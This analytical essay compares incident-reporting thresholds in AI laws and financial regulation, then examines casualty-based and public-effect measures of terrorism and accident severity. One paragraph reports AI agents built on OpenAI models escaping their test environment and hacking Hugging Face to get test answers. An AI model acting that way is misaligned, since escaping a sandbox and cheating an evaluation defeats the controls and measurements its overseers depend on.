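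"Bodily injury" seems to exclude mental illness. "Serious injury" is less clear, because the law doesn't define it. Elsewhere the law refers to "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" without the word "physical" must be broader. The law explicitly includes intangible property in its definition of property, so it is clearer about intangible losses to owners than about psychological harm.

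New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that period can start once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

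The original bills set a higher threshold than 50 people. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives New York's original threshold as 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The figure of 50 looks more like a political judgement than a finding about how many casualties make an incident catastrophic.

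In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial harm was limited. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the incident in California, New York or Illinois, whose law uses the same definition. Only the deception category could apply, and they doubt that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Herbosch (2026), writing with Hannes Bastians, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable in the EU.

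### Company safety frameworks

California requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds mainly help a company decide which safeguards a model needs, so they can be much higher than a sensible threshold for reporting incidents.

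The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people could therefore be a catastrophe under California's definition but not severe harm under OpenAI's. Neither definition mentions psychological harm. A company that signs the EU Code must also consider harmful manipulation and explain how it decides whether its models' risks are acceptable. California's law does not require this for manipulation.

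### Thresholds that count something other than casualties

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks and other financial firms, has numerical thresholds for several features of an incident involving their computer systems. Gomez and colleagues list them:

- clients: more than 10 percent of users, or 100,000 clients, affected
- duration: more than 24 hours
- countries: two or more EU member states affected
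- cost: more than €100,000

A firm can check most of these figures in its own records, and none depends on anyone being injured. DORA's cost threshold is also thousands of times lower than California's. DORA requires firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, so many small failures could become reportable together, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident.

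DORA counts how many people an incident affected but doesn't measure how badly, which is a weakness in a model for AI harms. A customer who couldn't log in for a day counts the same as one who spent that day believing their savings were gone. Still, DORA shows that a threshold can be precise without counting casualties.

### Why legislators use casualty thresholds

One reason to use a numerical casualty threshold is that a company can apply a figure of 50 people more consistently than a phrase like "significant social harm". California's legislature wanted "standardized, and objective reporting", and Gomez and colleagues, who criticise the figure, agree that it gives a clear trigger. But a developer must still judge whether its model "materially contributed" to the deaths.

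High thresholds also limit the burden on companies. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its successor as taking "a very light-touch approach". This argument seems weaker for reporting than for other duties. The laws already exempt most companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting of this part of the EU Code say they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. California's reporting form need only ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that such light requirements could cover many more incidents. They also point out that governments will hear about mass deaths anyway, so requiring companies to report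 them adds little.

The risk of too many reports is a better argument for a high threshold. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No regulator could investigate each case as a separate incident. This is a reason for some threshold, but not necessarily one based on casualties. Counting people with a diagnosed illness would also filter out most reports, although companies would find that number much harder to obtain than a death toll.

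The right threshold also depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few tried both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable for them. Wei and Heim suggest that the two goals may need separate systems, because companies are less willing to volunteer information that may lead to a fine. A legislature could keep a high threshold for mandatory reports and open a voluntary channel for psychological harm, though it would learn through that channel only what companies chose to disclose.

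### The same breach under each text

Gomez and colleagues use a breach affecting 10,000 people to show what California's thresholds miss. A more detailed version shows how the other texts would apply. Suppose a European bank with 80,000 customers uses a credit-scoring system built on a frontier model. Attackers trick the system into publishing the debts and missed payments of 10,000 customers. All of them are distressed, but nobody dies, is physically injured or becomes seriously ill, and the bank loses €2 million.

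| Text | Who would report | Would the breach count? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of the credit-scoring system | Probably, once the high-risk rules apply | A large-scale infringement of data-protection obligations |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer of the model | Probably, within five days | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of the model | Almost certainly not | No bodily injury, and damage far below $1 billion |
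| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer of the model | Almost certainly not | The same definition as California's |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Not a reporting rule | Not severe harm | No deaths or grave injuries, and too little economic damage |
| DORA | The bank | Crosses at least two thresholds | 12.5 percent of customers affected, and a cost above €100,000 |

None of the results in the table depends on the customers' distress. Every result would probably be the same if the attackers had published equally private records that upset nobody.

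The breach would fall within the EU's health category if it caused even one customer to develop severe depression. In California, more than 50 such customers might meet the injury threshold if a court accepted mental illness as "serious injury". The breach would also have to involve one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, which would be hard to establish when human attackers had directed the model.

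## The case for counting deaths and injuries

People who favour counting casualties can accept that fear does harm. Their main argument is that deaths come closest to a measure that gives the same answer whoever applies it. A death usually leaves a body, a name and an official record, so a sceptic can check it. It is also the same unit in every country and decade, whereas questions about fear vary between surveys. Attackers, newspapers and governments can exaggerate public fear much more easily than they can invent several hundred victims.

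Data on financial losses are much worse than data on deaths and injuries. The economist Daniel Arce found that about 99.5 percent of entries in the Global Terrorism Database leave property damage blank or list it as unknown or minor.

The analysts who ran the US government's attack database, the Worldwide Incidents Tracking System, also put consistency first. John Wigle, who led the team, wrote in the journal Perspectives on Terrorism (2010) that a threshold should be one that different analysts will apply in the same way, "even if less useful". An earlier rule had required them to judge whether an injury was serious, which Wigle thought was hard to do from a distance. Consistency is therefore a stronger argument for counting deaths than for counting injuries.

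Gary LaFree, writing in the same issue, points out that terrorism databases cover every country at least partly, while comparisons of ordinary homicide are mostly limited to rich Western-style democracies. He also warns that governments censor the news reports the databases rely on. A government can therefore hide part of a death toll, even though the toll may be hard to inflate.

People can disagree about which deaths to count even when nobody disputes that they happened. Until 2004 the US government's annual terrorism report covered only attacks that were both "international" and "significant". In August of that year, bombers destroyed two Russian airliners in one coordinated attack. Only one of the planes qualified, because it had two Israeli passengers. The bombing of a Philippine ferry, which killed more than 100 people, did not qualify. Of the 3,195 incidents analysts recorded for 2004,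 651 met both criteria.

A harder case came in 2005, when nearly 1,000 pilgrims died in a stampede on a bridge in Baghdad after a rumour that a suicide bomber was among them. Some experts wanted to record the stampede as terrorism because terrorists had created the fear that caused the panic. Wigle thinks the database was right to exclude it, since the legal definition required premeditated violence and nobody had attacked the crowd. This rule is consistent, but a count that follows it can leave out people who died because of the fear terrorism caused.

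### What a death toll makes possible

A simple count of deaths can help researchers estimate how likely severe attacks are. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, define an attack's severity as the number of people it killed. They wanted to know whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event or one that the record of smaller attacks should have led people to expect.

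Most fatal attacks kill only a few people, and very few kill hundreds or thousands. Among attacks with at least ten deaths, the death tolls fit a power law, in which the probability of exactly x deaths is proportional to x^−2.4. Under this law, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100.

Clauset and Woodard started with 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and removed the one they were asking about. They drew thousands of random samples from the rest, fitted a curve to the largest attacks in each sample, and calculated how likely an attack with at least 2,749 deaths would be. That was the reported toll in New York. In one version, each deadly attack had about a 0.000027 chance of being so large, which gives a probability of at least one over the whole period of roughly

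1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

Other plausible curves gave estimates from 11 to 35 percent, so an attack of that size was not especially surprising. The same method gave a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack that large between 2012 and 2021 if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year worldwide, and a 4 to 12 percent chance if they fell to about 400.

This kind of analysis needs a scale with meaningful ratios, like a count of deaths. A researcher who had only ordinal ratings, such as those in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, could not fit the curve.

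Clauset and Woodard note that their method would work for injuries, economic cost or political impact as well as deaths, as far as these can be quantified. Deaths are more practical to use because researchers already have decades of figures on them.

The forecasts also depend on the future resembling the past. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of predicting in 1864 how many US presidents would be killed in office over the next 40 years. Past data alone would have suggested none, but assassins killed three. Pooling attacks from all over the world is another weakness. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) reports that the power law still holds when researchers separate attacks by weapon or by the target country's level of development,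 but not when they separate them by region or tactic. The global curve may therefore be a poor guide to the risk in any one region.

The severity of an event also depends on where it begins and ends. Wigle says analysts could count 11 September as one, two, three or four attacks. Clauset and Woodard's figure of 2,749 treats the two towers as one event and leaves out the deaths at the Pentagon and in Pennsylvania. Counting deaths therefore does not avoid the difficulty of defining an event, which editors of the AI Incident Database also had with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

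### Putting injuries and deaths on one scale

From 1970 to 2016, terrorism killed an average of 8,338 people a year and injured 10,785, according to the Global Terrorism Database. Arce developed a method for combining deaths and injuries into one total, which he calls disability-adjusted lives lost. He expresses injuries as fractions of a life and adds them to the number of deaths. The total therefore reflects injuries as serious as the loss of a leg without treating a burst eardrum as equal to a death.

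The fractions are disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Most of Arce's come from the Global Burden of Disease, a research project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* (Ferrari, Charlson and colleagues, 2013) describes how the project obtained its weights for 2010. About 31,000 people, surveyed in five countries and online, read pairs of short descriptions of health problems and chose the healthier state in each pair. Researchers used these choices to rank the conditions, then placed them between 0 and 1 using further questions that compared the benefits of saving lives with those of preventing illness.

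Arce's calculation has five steps:

1. Use medical studies to find what share of the people injured in a given kind of attack have each injury or mental disorder (f).
2. Subtract the share of the general population who would have had it anyway (b).
3. Multiply the result by the disability weight (w).
4. Add up these figures for all the injuries and disorders, and multiply by the number of people injured (N).
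5. Add the number of deaths (D).

As a formula:

disability-adjusted lives lost = D + N × Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − bᵢ)

For example, Arce assumes that 25 percent of survivors have major depression, compared with 3.9 percent of European adults in an ordinary year, and attributes the difference of 21.1 percentage points to the attack. Ferrari and colleagues give major depression an average weight of 0.23. With that weight, depression among 100 survivors would add 100 × 0.23 × 0.211, or about 4.9 lives, to the total.

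Arce applied the method to nine kinds of attack, including six kinds of bombing. Without the subtraction in step 2, a typical mass shooting came to about 101 disability-adjusted lives lost, an attack combining guns and explosives to 60, and a suicide bombing to 50. These figures are high because his data came from unusually large attacks.

For terrorism as a whole, counting injuries as well as deaths raised the average yearly toll from 8,338 deaths to 12,628 disability-adjusted lives lost, an increase of 51 percent. The average injury counted as about 0.4 of a life. Economists had previously used 0.57, a figure based on 21 attacks in France, 20 of them bombings. Arce compares the adjusted total with US spending on homeland security and questions whether the spending is justified.

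The figure of 12,628 is much less certain than the death toll. Many injuries have no exact match in the Global Burden of Disease, so Arce used a low and a high weight for each. An injury in a suicide bombing could count as anything from 0.14 to 0.98 of a life. Victims of vehicle attacks often have several injuries, and the high weights for these added up to more than 1. Arce capped the sum at 1, so each injured person counted the same as a dead one. That can't be right for most survivors, which suggests that the high weights are too high or that adding them exaggerates the harm.

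To compare terrorism with diseases, Arce multiplied the lives lost by the years victims could otherwise have expected to live. The result was about 500,000 to 800,000 years of healthy life lost annually. Terrorism would have ranked 266th among the 291 conditions then in the Global Burden of Disease. When he calculated these burdens for individual kinds of attack, he didn't subtract what would have happened anyway, because most published disease burdens don't include that adjustment.

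The rank is now dated, since *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* uses a longer list. It is also based on a 47-year average, which hides large changes. In Clauset and Woodard's data, for example, deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

A more serious problem is that multiplying by remaining life expectancy treats every injury as permanent. This is reasonable for an amputation but not for most depression, since Ferrari and colleagues put the average episode at 37.7 weeks. Arce does not correct for this because he thinks his figures are already too low for other reasons, such as leaving out people who never went to hospital and people who were not at the scene. Those errors do go in the opposite direction, but there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel out the overestimate.

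### Adding people who were not there

Arce's method already includes some psychosocial impact. Besides depression, he counts post-traumatic stress disorder, which he assumes affects 18 percent of survivors after most kinds of attack. He excludes the victims' families and people who watched the attack on television or online. The method therefore counts both physical and mental harm, but only to people who were present at the attack.

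That line is hard to justify on grounds of severity, because being at home during an attack does not make a person's depression any milder. The Global Burden of Disease does not attribute depression to attacks either. Its 2021 edition has a category for injuries from "conflict and terrorism", as *Comparative Assessment of the Burden of Injury in Sub-Saharan Africa* shows, but it counts all depression together, whatever the cause. However, according to *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders in 204 countries* (2022), it does use each country's recent death rate from war and terrorism to help estimate how common depression and anxiety are there.

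Nothing in the arithmetic prevents someone from adding the people who were not there. Salguero, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues (2011), in *Major depressive disorder following terrorist attacks*, reviewed studies of depression and put the risk in the general population at 4 to 10 percent in the first few months after an attack. Suppose that an attack kills 100 people in a city with a million other adults, and leave the injured aside. The calculation then needs these assumptions:

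- **Risk:** 4 to 10 percent of the million adults have depression after the attack. The studies behind this range followed the attacks of 11 September and the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which were both deadlier than this one.
- **Baseline:** 3.9 percent would have had depression anyway, which is Arce's yearly figure for European adults.
- **Weight:** each case has the average disability weight of 0.23.
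- **Duration:** each case is one episode of 37.7 weeks.
- **Value of a death:** each person killed loses 50 years of healthy life. This is a round number chosen for the example.
- **Other illness:** nobody has any other disorder because of the attack.

At the low end, the attack causes depression in 0.1 percent of the adults, or 1,000 people. They lose 1,000 × 0.23 × 37.7/52, or about 167 years of healthy life, which is equivalent to about three deaths. At the high end, the attack causes 61,000 cases, equivalent to about 203 deaths. Including the 100 people killed, the total is equivalent to between 103 and 303 deaths.

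The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many lives the non-victims would add to the 100 deaths.

| Change | If 4% have depression | If 10% have depression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 203 |
| Baseline of 2.6% instead of 3.9% | 47 | 247 |
| Every case mild (weight 0.16) | 2 | 142 |
| Every case severe (weight 0.66) | 10 | 584 |
| Every case lasts for life, as in Arce's method | 230 | 14,030 |

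The last row shows how much duration matters. If depression lasted for life, one attack on one city could cost more than Arce's estimate for all terrorism worldwide in an average year. His shortcut may be tolerable for a few hundred survivors, but it would be badly misleading for a million people.

The second row is included because the risk and the baseline cover different periods. The baseline covers a year, but some of the studies behind the 4 to 10 percent asked about the past two weeks or month, and others about any time since the attack. *Prevalence and sociodemographic associations of common mental disorders*, a study of Greece, suggests that the yearly rate of depression is at least 1.5 times the monthly rate. Dividing 3.9 percent by 1.5 gives a monthly baseline of 2.6 percent, which barely changes the high estimate but makes the low one about 14 times larger.

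The low estimate could also be zero. A survey of New York six months after 11 September found that 9.4 percent of people had been depressed since the attacks, but only 3.9 percent in the past 30 days. Salguero and colleagues interpret the second figure as a return to normal. They can't be sure, because none of the studies they reviewed had a control group, and the baselines came from whole countries rather than the cities attacked.

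The disability weights are also disputed. *Review of disability weight studies* found published weights for severe depression ranging from 0.147 to 0.83, so two researchers who agreed on the number of severe cases could still produce estimates of the harm that differ more than fivefold.

In *Beyond the headlines*, Pickard, Bove and Efthyvoulou (2026) count non-victims without relying on diagnosis. Using British surveys, they estimate that living within 100 km of an attack in the previous month lowers a person's life satisfaction by about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, which they calculate is equivalent to losing about £81. For a million adults, that would come to £81 million, or about 40 lives if a life were worth £2 million (another round number chosen for illustration). This falls within the range of the main example, although it measures something different. Only 28 of the 97 British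 attacks in their data killed anyone, so a death count would be zero for most of them.

Someone who favours counting casualties could reasonably refuse to add a figure that might be 3 or 203 to one everyone agrees is 100, because the sum would lose the precision that makes counting deaths attractive. But leaving non-victims out of the total amounts to assuming that the attack made none of them ill, which is the bottom of the plausible range.

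### Effects that have no disability weight

Better data on depression would narrow that range but would not help with effects that are not illnesses, because disability weights describe only losses of health. Someone who stops taking the train or no longer trusts their neighbours may still be healthy, in which case the method gives that change a value of zero, even if it affects millions of people.

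The scale doesn't measure political effects either. An attack that changes an election result or leads to a repressive law scores the same as one with no political effect if the deaths and illnesses are the same. Researchers could try to convert a political effect into lives by counting later deaths, for example in a war that followed the attack. But they would have to estimate how many of those deaths would have happened without the attack, and nobody could check that estimate the way they can check a death toll.

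None of these works applies the method to AI incidents, but it would presumably have the same limits there. It could include women who developed depression after Grok posted sexualised images of them, if anyone had counted the cases. An influence campaign that changed an election result without making anyone ill would score zero.

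## The case for measuring the effect on the public

People who would measure severity by the effect on the public think a scale is faulty if it gives a successful influence campaign a score of zero. Their argument began with terrorism, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Terrorists attack some people in order to influence others who are watching.
2. They often succeed, and the fear, disruption and political change among the people watching can far exceed the harm to the direct victims.
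3. The severity of an event includes all the harm it causes, whoever suffers it.
4. A measure that covers only the direct victims therefore misses much of an attack's severity.

The conclusion depends on how large the wider effects are and on what severity includes. It doesn't strictly depend on the claim about motive, which explains why terrorism would have such large effects with so few casualties. This matters because much of the later disagreement among terrorism scholars was about motive.

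### Jenkins and the people watching

Brian Jenkins started the RAND Corporation's research on terrorism in 1972. In *Terrorism Works -- Sometimes*, Jenkins (1974) counted fewer than 500 incidents of international terrorism over six years, which killed 268 people, including terrorists, and injured 571. The United States alone had about 18,000 criminal homicides a year. The physical damage and ransoms came to several hundred million dollars, less than Americans lost to shoplifting each year. Yet terrorists had made headlines, disrupted travel and made governments around the world spend money on security. Some European governments had released terrorists or avoided putting them on trial, for fear of another attack.

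The contrast depends partly on what Jenkins counted, which was attacks on foreign diplomats and businessmen, attacks across borders, and hijackings. The conflict in Northern Ireland killed more people in 1972 than he counted worldwide in six years, and most of those deaths would fall outside his definition. Some of the public alarm he described was probably a response to violence he didn't count.

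*Rand's Research on Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1977) describes how a small group can have a large effect through shocking violence. The violence attracts attention and creates fear, and frightened people exaggerate the group's strength and the importance of its cause. Taking hostages works especially well because it prolongs the drama and puts pressure on a government. If the government frees some prisoners and every hostage goes home unhurt, the incident has a political effect but no casualties.

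Jenkins made his remark that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" while discussing a narrower question, whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons, at a 1975 meeting in Los Alamos, according to the Los Angeles Times profile *Calmly taking terror's measure*. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), he argued that the main attraction would be the fear and publicity attached to the word "nuclear". Two years later he offered the same remark as a possible explanation, besides technical difficulty, for why terrorists had not used chemical weapons or tried to kill large numbers of people with conventional explosives.

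The maxim is therefore a claim about what terrorists want, which Jenkins inferred from what they had and hadn't done. It isn't a measure of how bad their attacks were. Jenkins told the journalist Charles Foley that killing was "incidental" to terrorists, and Foley, in *Sedition on the television*, counted this among RAND's odder conclusions. Even if Jenkins was right about the terrorists' priorities, a death that was incidental to their plan is as bad as any other.

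His work on nuclear threats better supports a wider measure of severity. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) considered minor nuclear incidents and hoaxes more likely than a nuclear explosion, and expected their political repercussions to exceed the danger to public safety. A hoax that led a city to evacuate might cause no casualties, but it would still seem harmful.

However, Jenkins did not think the public's alarm was a good guide to the danger. In *The Psychological Implications of Media-Covered Terrorism* (1981), he called the amount of terrorist violence trivial by world standards and suggested that the greatest danger might be a public reaction that threatened democracy. People might come to see the laws protecting their liberties as obstacles to defeating terrorism.

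Someone who favours counting casualties can use the same evidence to suggest that, if the violence was trivial and people panicked, a severity score should correct for their mistake rather than reproduce it. Widespread fear is poor evidence that an attack killed many people or that another is likely. But the fear is a harm in itself. Somebody who lies awake worrying about a very unlikely attack still loses sleep, and a business that closes because of a false alarm still loses money. Counting these losses in a severity score doesn't require accepting the beliefs that caused them.

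### Hoffman's challenge

Hoffman (1995), in *Holy Terror*, argued that religious terrorists had less reason than secular ones to limit the killing. Secular groups usually want support from a wider community, which they could lose by killing too many people. Religious terrorists, he thought, saw violence as a divine duty and acted "for no audience but themselves". They had no outside supporters to alienate and could regard anyone outside their faith as a target. Of the terrorist groups he identified, none of the 11 active in 1968 was religious, but at least a fifth of the about 50 active by the early 1990s were.

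Shi'a Islamist groups had committed 8 percent of international terrorist incidents since 1982 but caused 30 percent of the deaths. From these figures, their average incident killed about five times as many people as the average incident by anybody else:

(30 ÷ 8) ÷ (70 ÷ 92) ≈ 4.9

An average like this can depend on a few very large attacks. For example, the Los Angeles Times gives death tolls of 63 and 242 for two suicide bombings in Beirut in 1983. The comparison also covers only one religious tradition over about a decade, and "anybody else" includes other religious groups. It is reasonable evidence that some terrorists were willing to kill many people, but weaker evidence that religion was the reason.

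More importantly, an attack can affect an audience that the attackers didn't care about. President Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after the Beirut bombings, and that effect would be the same whether the bombers had planned it or acted purely from religious duty. Hoffman's own examples also include a plot that needed millions of people to react. In 1984 an Israeli court convicted a group of extremists of plotting to blow up the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem, partly to provoke a war between Muslims and Jews that would force the Messiah to intervene.

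Hoffman's argument weakens any assumption that terrorists will keep the number of deaths low, but it doesn't show that public effects are unimportant. If terrorists no longer limit deaths, a measure of severity based only on the effect on the audience would leave out much of the harm.

Jenkins came to accept much of this. In *Unconquerable Nation* (2006), he explained that the original maxim referred to limits terrorists had placed on themselves because they worried about their self-image, the unity of their group, losing supporters and a public backlash. By the mid-1980s these limits were clearly weakening. He revised the maxim to say that many terrorists, though not all, now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead".

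He reported 11 international attacks with at least 25 deaths in the 1970s, 19 in the 1980s, 12 in the 1990s and 19 between 2000 and early 2006. The rate in the last period was about three a year, compared with just over one in the 1990s. The fall in the 1990s makes it hard to see a steady trend towards deadlier attacks, and the figures leave out domestic attacks.

Jenkins gave several reasons for the escalation, including terrorists' growing skill, the influence of more ruthless members and the rise of religious extremism. Another reason was that terrorism had become common, so groups had to do something worse to keep the public's attention. If that is right, some terrorists kill more people to reach a larger audience. Deaths and effects on the public might then rise together, which would make casualties a better proxy for those effects than they were in 1974.

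Some of the fear that people report after an attack may have been there already. *Catastrophe Update*, a review of Jenkins's 2008 book on nuclear terrorism, describes his view that America had experienced nuclear terror without any nuclear terrorism. He blamed politicians, terrorism experts, film producers and journalists for spreading alarm. Hobson (2023), in *A Lot of People Watching*, criticises Jenkins for showing little concern that experts had also shaped the public's perceptions of who terrorists were.

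### A severity index that includes the audience

Georges-Abeyie (1984), in *Toward the Development of a Terrorism Severity Index*, proposed an index that would include measures of severity for the general public and for the "social control sectors", such as the police. It would also include factors that the news media considered important, since the media report and interpret events for everyone else. Officials could use it alongside a separate index of appropriate responses.

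This is the closest thing in the older terrorism literature to today's severity scales for AI incidents, and it allows for disagreement between groups about how severe an incident is. A kidnapped diplomat might be a major story for the press and an emergency for the police, while most of the public carry on as usual. Keeping the three assessments separate would show this difference, whereas combining them would require deciding whose opinion counts for more.

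Ratings of how serious an attack was don't measure fear, though, and neither did the Dutch poll after Theo van Gogh's murder. Someone may rate a nearby bomb threat as minor but still stop using the train. Georges-Abeyie's index would also need data on fear and behaviour to measure psychosocial impact.

The proposal is also somewhat circular. Georges-Abeyie wanted the index to separate fact from fiction in terrorist threats and to help people judge how governments responded. But if the media's priorities help determine the severity score, heavy coverage can raise the score and then appear to be justified by it. The same could happen with the police. Jenkins (1980), in *The Study of Terrorism*, had already reported that the amount of international terrorism the public perceived often depended on the kind of incident, its location and its coverage rather than on the level of violence.

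### Accidents as signals

The argument for measuring public effects doesn't have to involve terrorists. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, made a similar case about accidents, where there is usually nobody trying to frighten anyone. They were objecting to models in which the social cost of an accident depends only on the number of people it kills, N:

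social cost = k × N^α

Here k is a constant that sets the units, and α determines how much extra weight a large accident receives. With k = 1, the table compares one accident that kills 100 people with 100 accidents that kill one person each.

| α | One accident with 100 deaths | 100 accidents with one death each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 251 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |

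A common view was that α should be greater than 1, because one large disaster is worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths. This view has some merit, since a disaster that kills half the adults in a town also takes away the people who would have looked after the survivors. But someone could argue for a value below 1 on the grounds that people feel the difference between no deaths and one much more strongly than the difference between 100 and 101.

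The choice of α can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If Clauset and Woodard's power law for terrorist attacks, which has an exponent of −2.4, held for attacks of any size, the average social cost of an attack would be infinite for any α of 1.4 or more. Real attacks can't kill an unlimited number of people, but with an α that high, the total would still mostly reflect the few largest attacks on record.

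Slovic and colleagues tested whether people give large accidents this extra weight. When they asked people to choose a policy as a regulator would, over 70 percent chose to minimise the average number of deaths. This choice corresponds to α = 1, where every death counts equally, however many people die together.

That result is evidence against the usual reason for setting α above 1. It also somewhat supports counting casualties, because most participants were content to go by the expected number of deaths when they had to make policy. However, a choice between patterns of deaths can't show how much people care about things other than deaths.

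In a separate study, 21 people rated ten hypothetical accidents on several aspects of seriousness. The accidents differed in how many people they killed and in how much they suggested about future danger. For example, a meteorite that hit a stadium killed thousands of people but gave little information about the chance of another strike. A partial meltdown at a nuclear reactor killed only one person but suggested that reactors might be less safe than people had thought.

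The number of deaths largely determined how much suffering and grief participants thought an accident had caused. Their ratings of how worrying it was, and of how much public attention and policy work it deserved, depended more on what it suggested about future danger. This result helps separate two things people might mean by "serious", which are the suffering an accident caused and the concern and response it warrants. Casualty counts seem to match the first quite well.

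The study is too small to support much more than that. Twenty-one people are not a good sample of the public, and having only ten accidents makes it hard to separate the effect of deaths from that of other differences between the stories. The researchers also chose accidents in which the number of deaths didn't match how strongly the accident signaled future danger, so the ratings don't show how often that happens in reality. Finally, people were predicting their reactions to imaginary events and might behave differently after real ones.

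### How much an accident can reveal

The signal value of an event is how much it raises people's estimate of future danger from the same source. An invented example shows how this can be large even when nobody dies. Suppose people think there is a 90 percent chance that serious reactor accidents happen once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a 10 percent chance that they happen once in 500 years. On average, they expect

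0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 accidents per 10,000 years.

Now suppose that exactly one serious accident happens in the first 500 years of operation, added up over all reactors. An accident this early is much more likely if the higher rate is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10 to about 46 percent, and the expected number of accidents becomes

0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 20 ≈ 9.8 per 10,000 years.

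The estimate has more than tripled, and the calculation didn't use the number of people killed. A single bus crash would barely change anyone's estimate of the danger from buses, because we already have decades of records about them. Signal value should therefore be highest for technologies that people know little about, which may include some AI systems.

People don't usually do these calculations, and they may overreact or underreact. But the example shows that a strong reaction to an accident with few deaths can be rational.

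It also shows why signal value should not simply become part of a severity score. Signal value concerns how likely similar events are, which is separate from severity. If an accident reveals a danger that was already there, the new estimate may even be a benefit, because people can do something about the danger. Slovic and colleagues were interested in the consequences of people revising their estimates, such as new regulations and lost business. Those consequences can count towards severity, but adding the signal as well would count the same thing twice.

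### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody died in the accident, so its social cost in the N^α model is zero for any positive α. Slovic and colleagues used the accident to show that such models miss most of the effects an accident can have.

More than 100,000 people left the area. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the main health effect was mental distress, most of it short-lived. The plant's owner lost a nearly new reactor and faced an expensive clean-up. American regulators imposed stricter rules on other nuclear plants, and public opposition to nuclear power grew.

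A severity rating of zero for all this would be hard to defend. The evacuation and the damage to the reactor clearly resulted from the accident. Its role in the decline of the American nuclear industry is less clear, because utilities had been cancelling orders for new reactors since the mid-1970s, when growth in demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose. The stricter rules cost money but may also have prevented later accidents, and an estimate that counted their full cost without subtracting any such benefit would make Three Mile Island look too severe.

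Slovic and colleagues recommend replacing functions of the number of deaths with models that detail the events and consequences likely to follow an accident. This makes sense, but it gives up the formula's main advantage, that anybody with a death toll can use it. Two analysts could agree about everything that happened at Three Mile Island and still disagree about which later costs it caused.

### The social amplification of risk

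In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and several colleagues published a framework called the social amplification of risk, which tries to explain why some events that do little direct harm have such large effects. In this framework, information about an event first passes through scientists, journalists, government agencies, campaign groups, and friends and neighbours. Each of these "amplification stations" can strengthen the message, weaken it or change its meaning. People then interpret what they hear according to their values, their trust in the institutions involved and how much future danger the event seems to signal.

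People may respond to an incident by avoiding a product, selling their homes, suing a company or demanding a new law. The effects of these responses, called ripples in the framework, can spread from the direct victims to the company responsible, then to the rest of its industry and sometimes to other technologies.

The Three Mile Island accident fits this account well. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in American cinemas 12 days earlier. The film probably made the news more frightening, but there is no way to measure by how much.

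The framework also allows for the opposite process, in which people pay too little attention to a serious danger. Something similar can happen with terrorism. Jenkins observed in 1981 that public attitudes hardened as news coverage made terrorism commonplace. The tenth bombing in a campaign might therefore cause less new fear than the first, even if both killed the same number of people. A measure of public reaction would then rate the tenth as less severe, which may be accurate for fear but would understate the harm to the victims.

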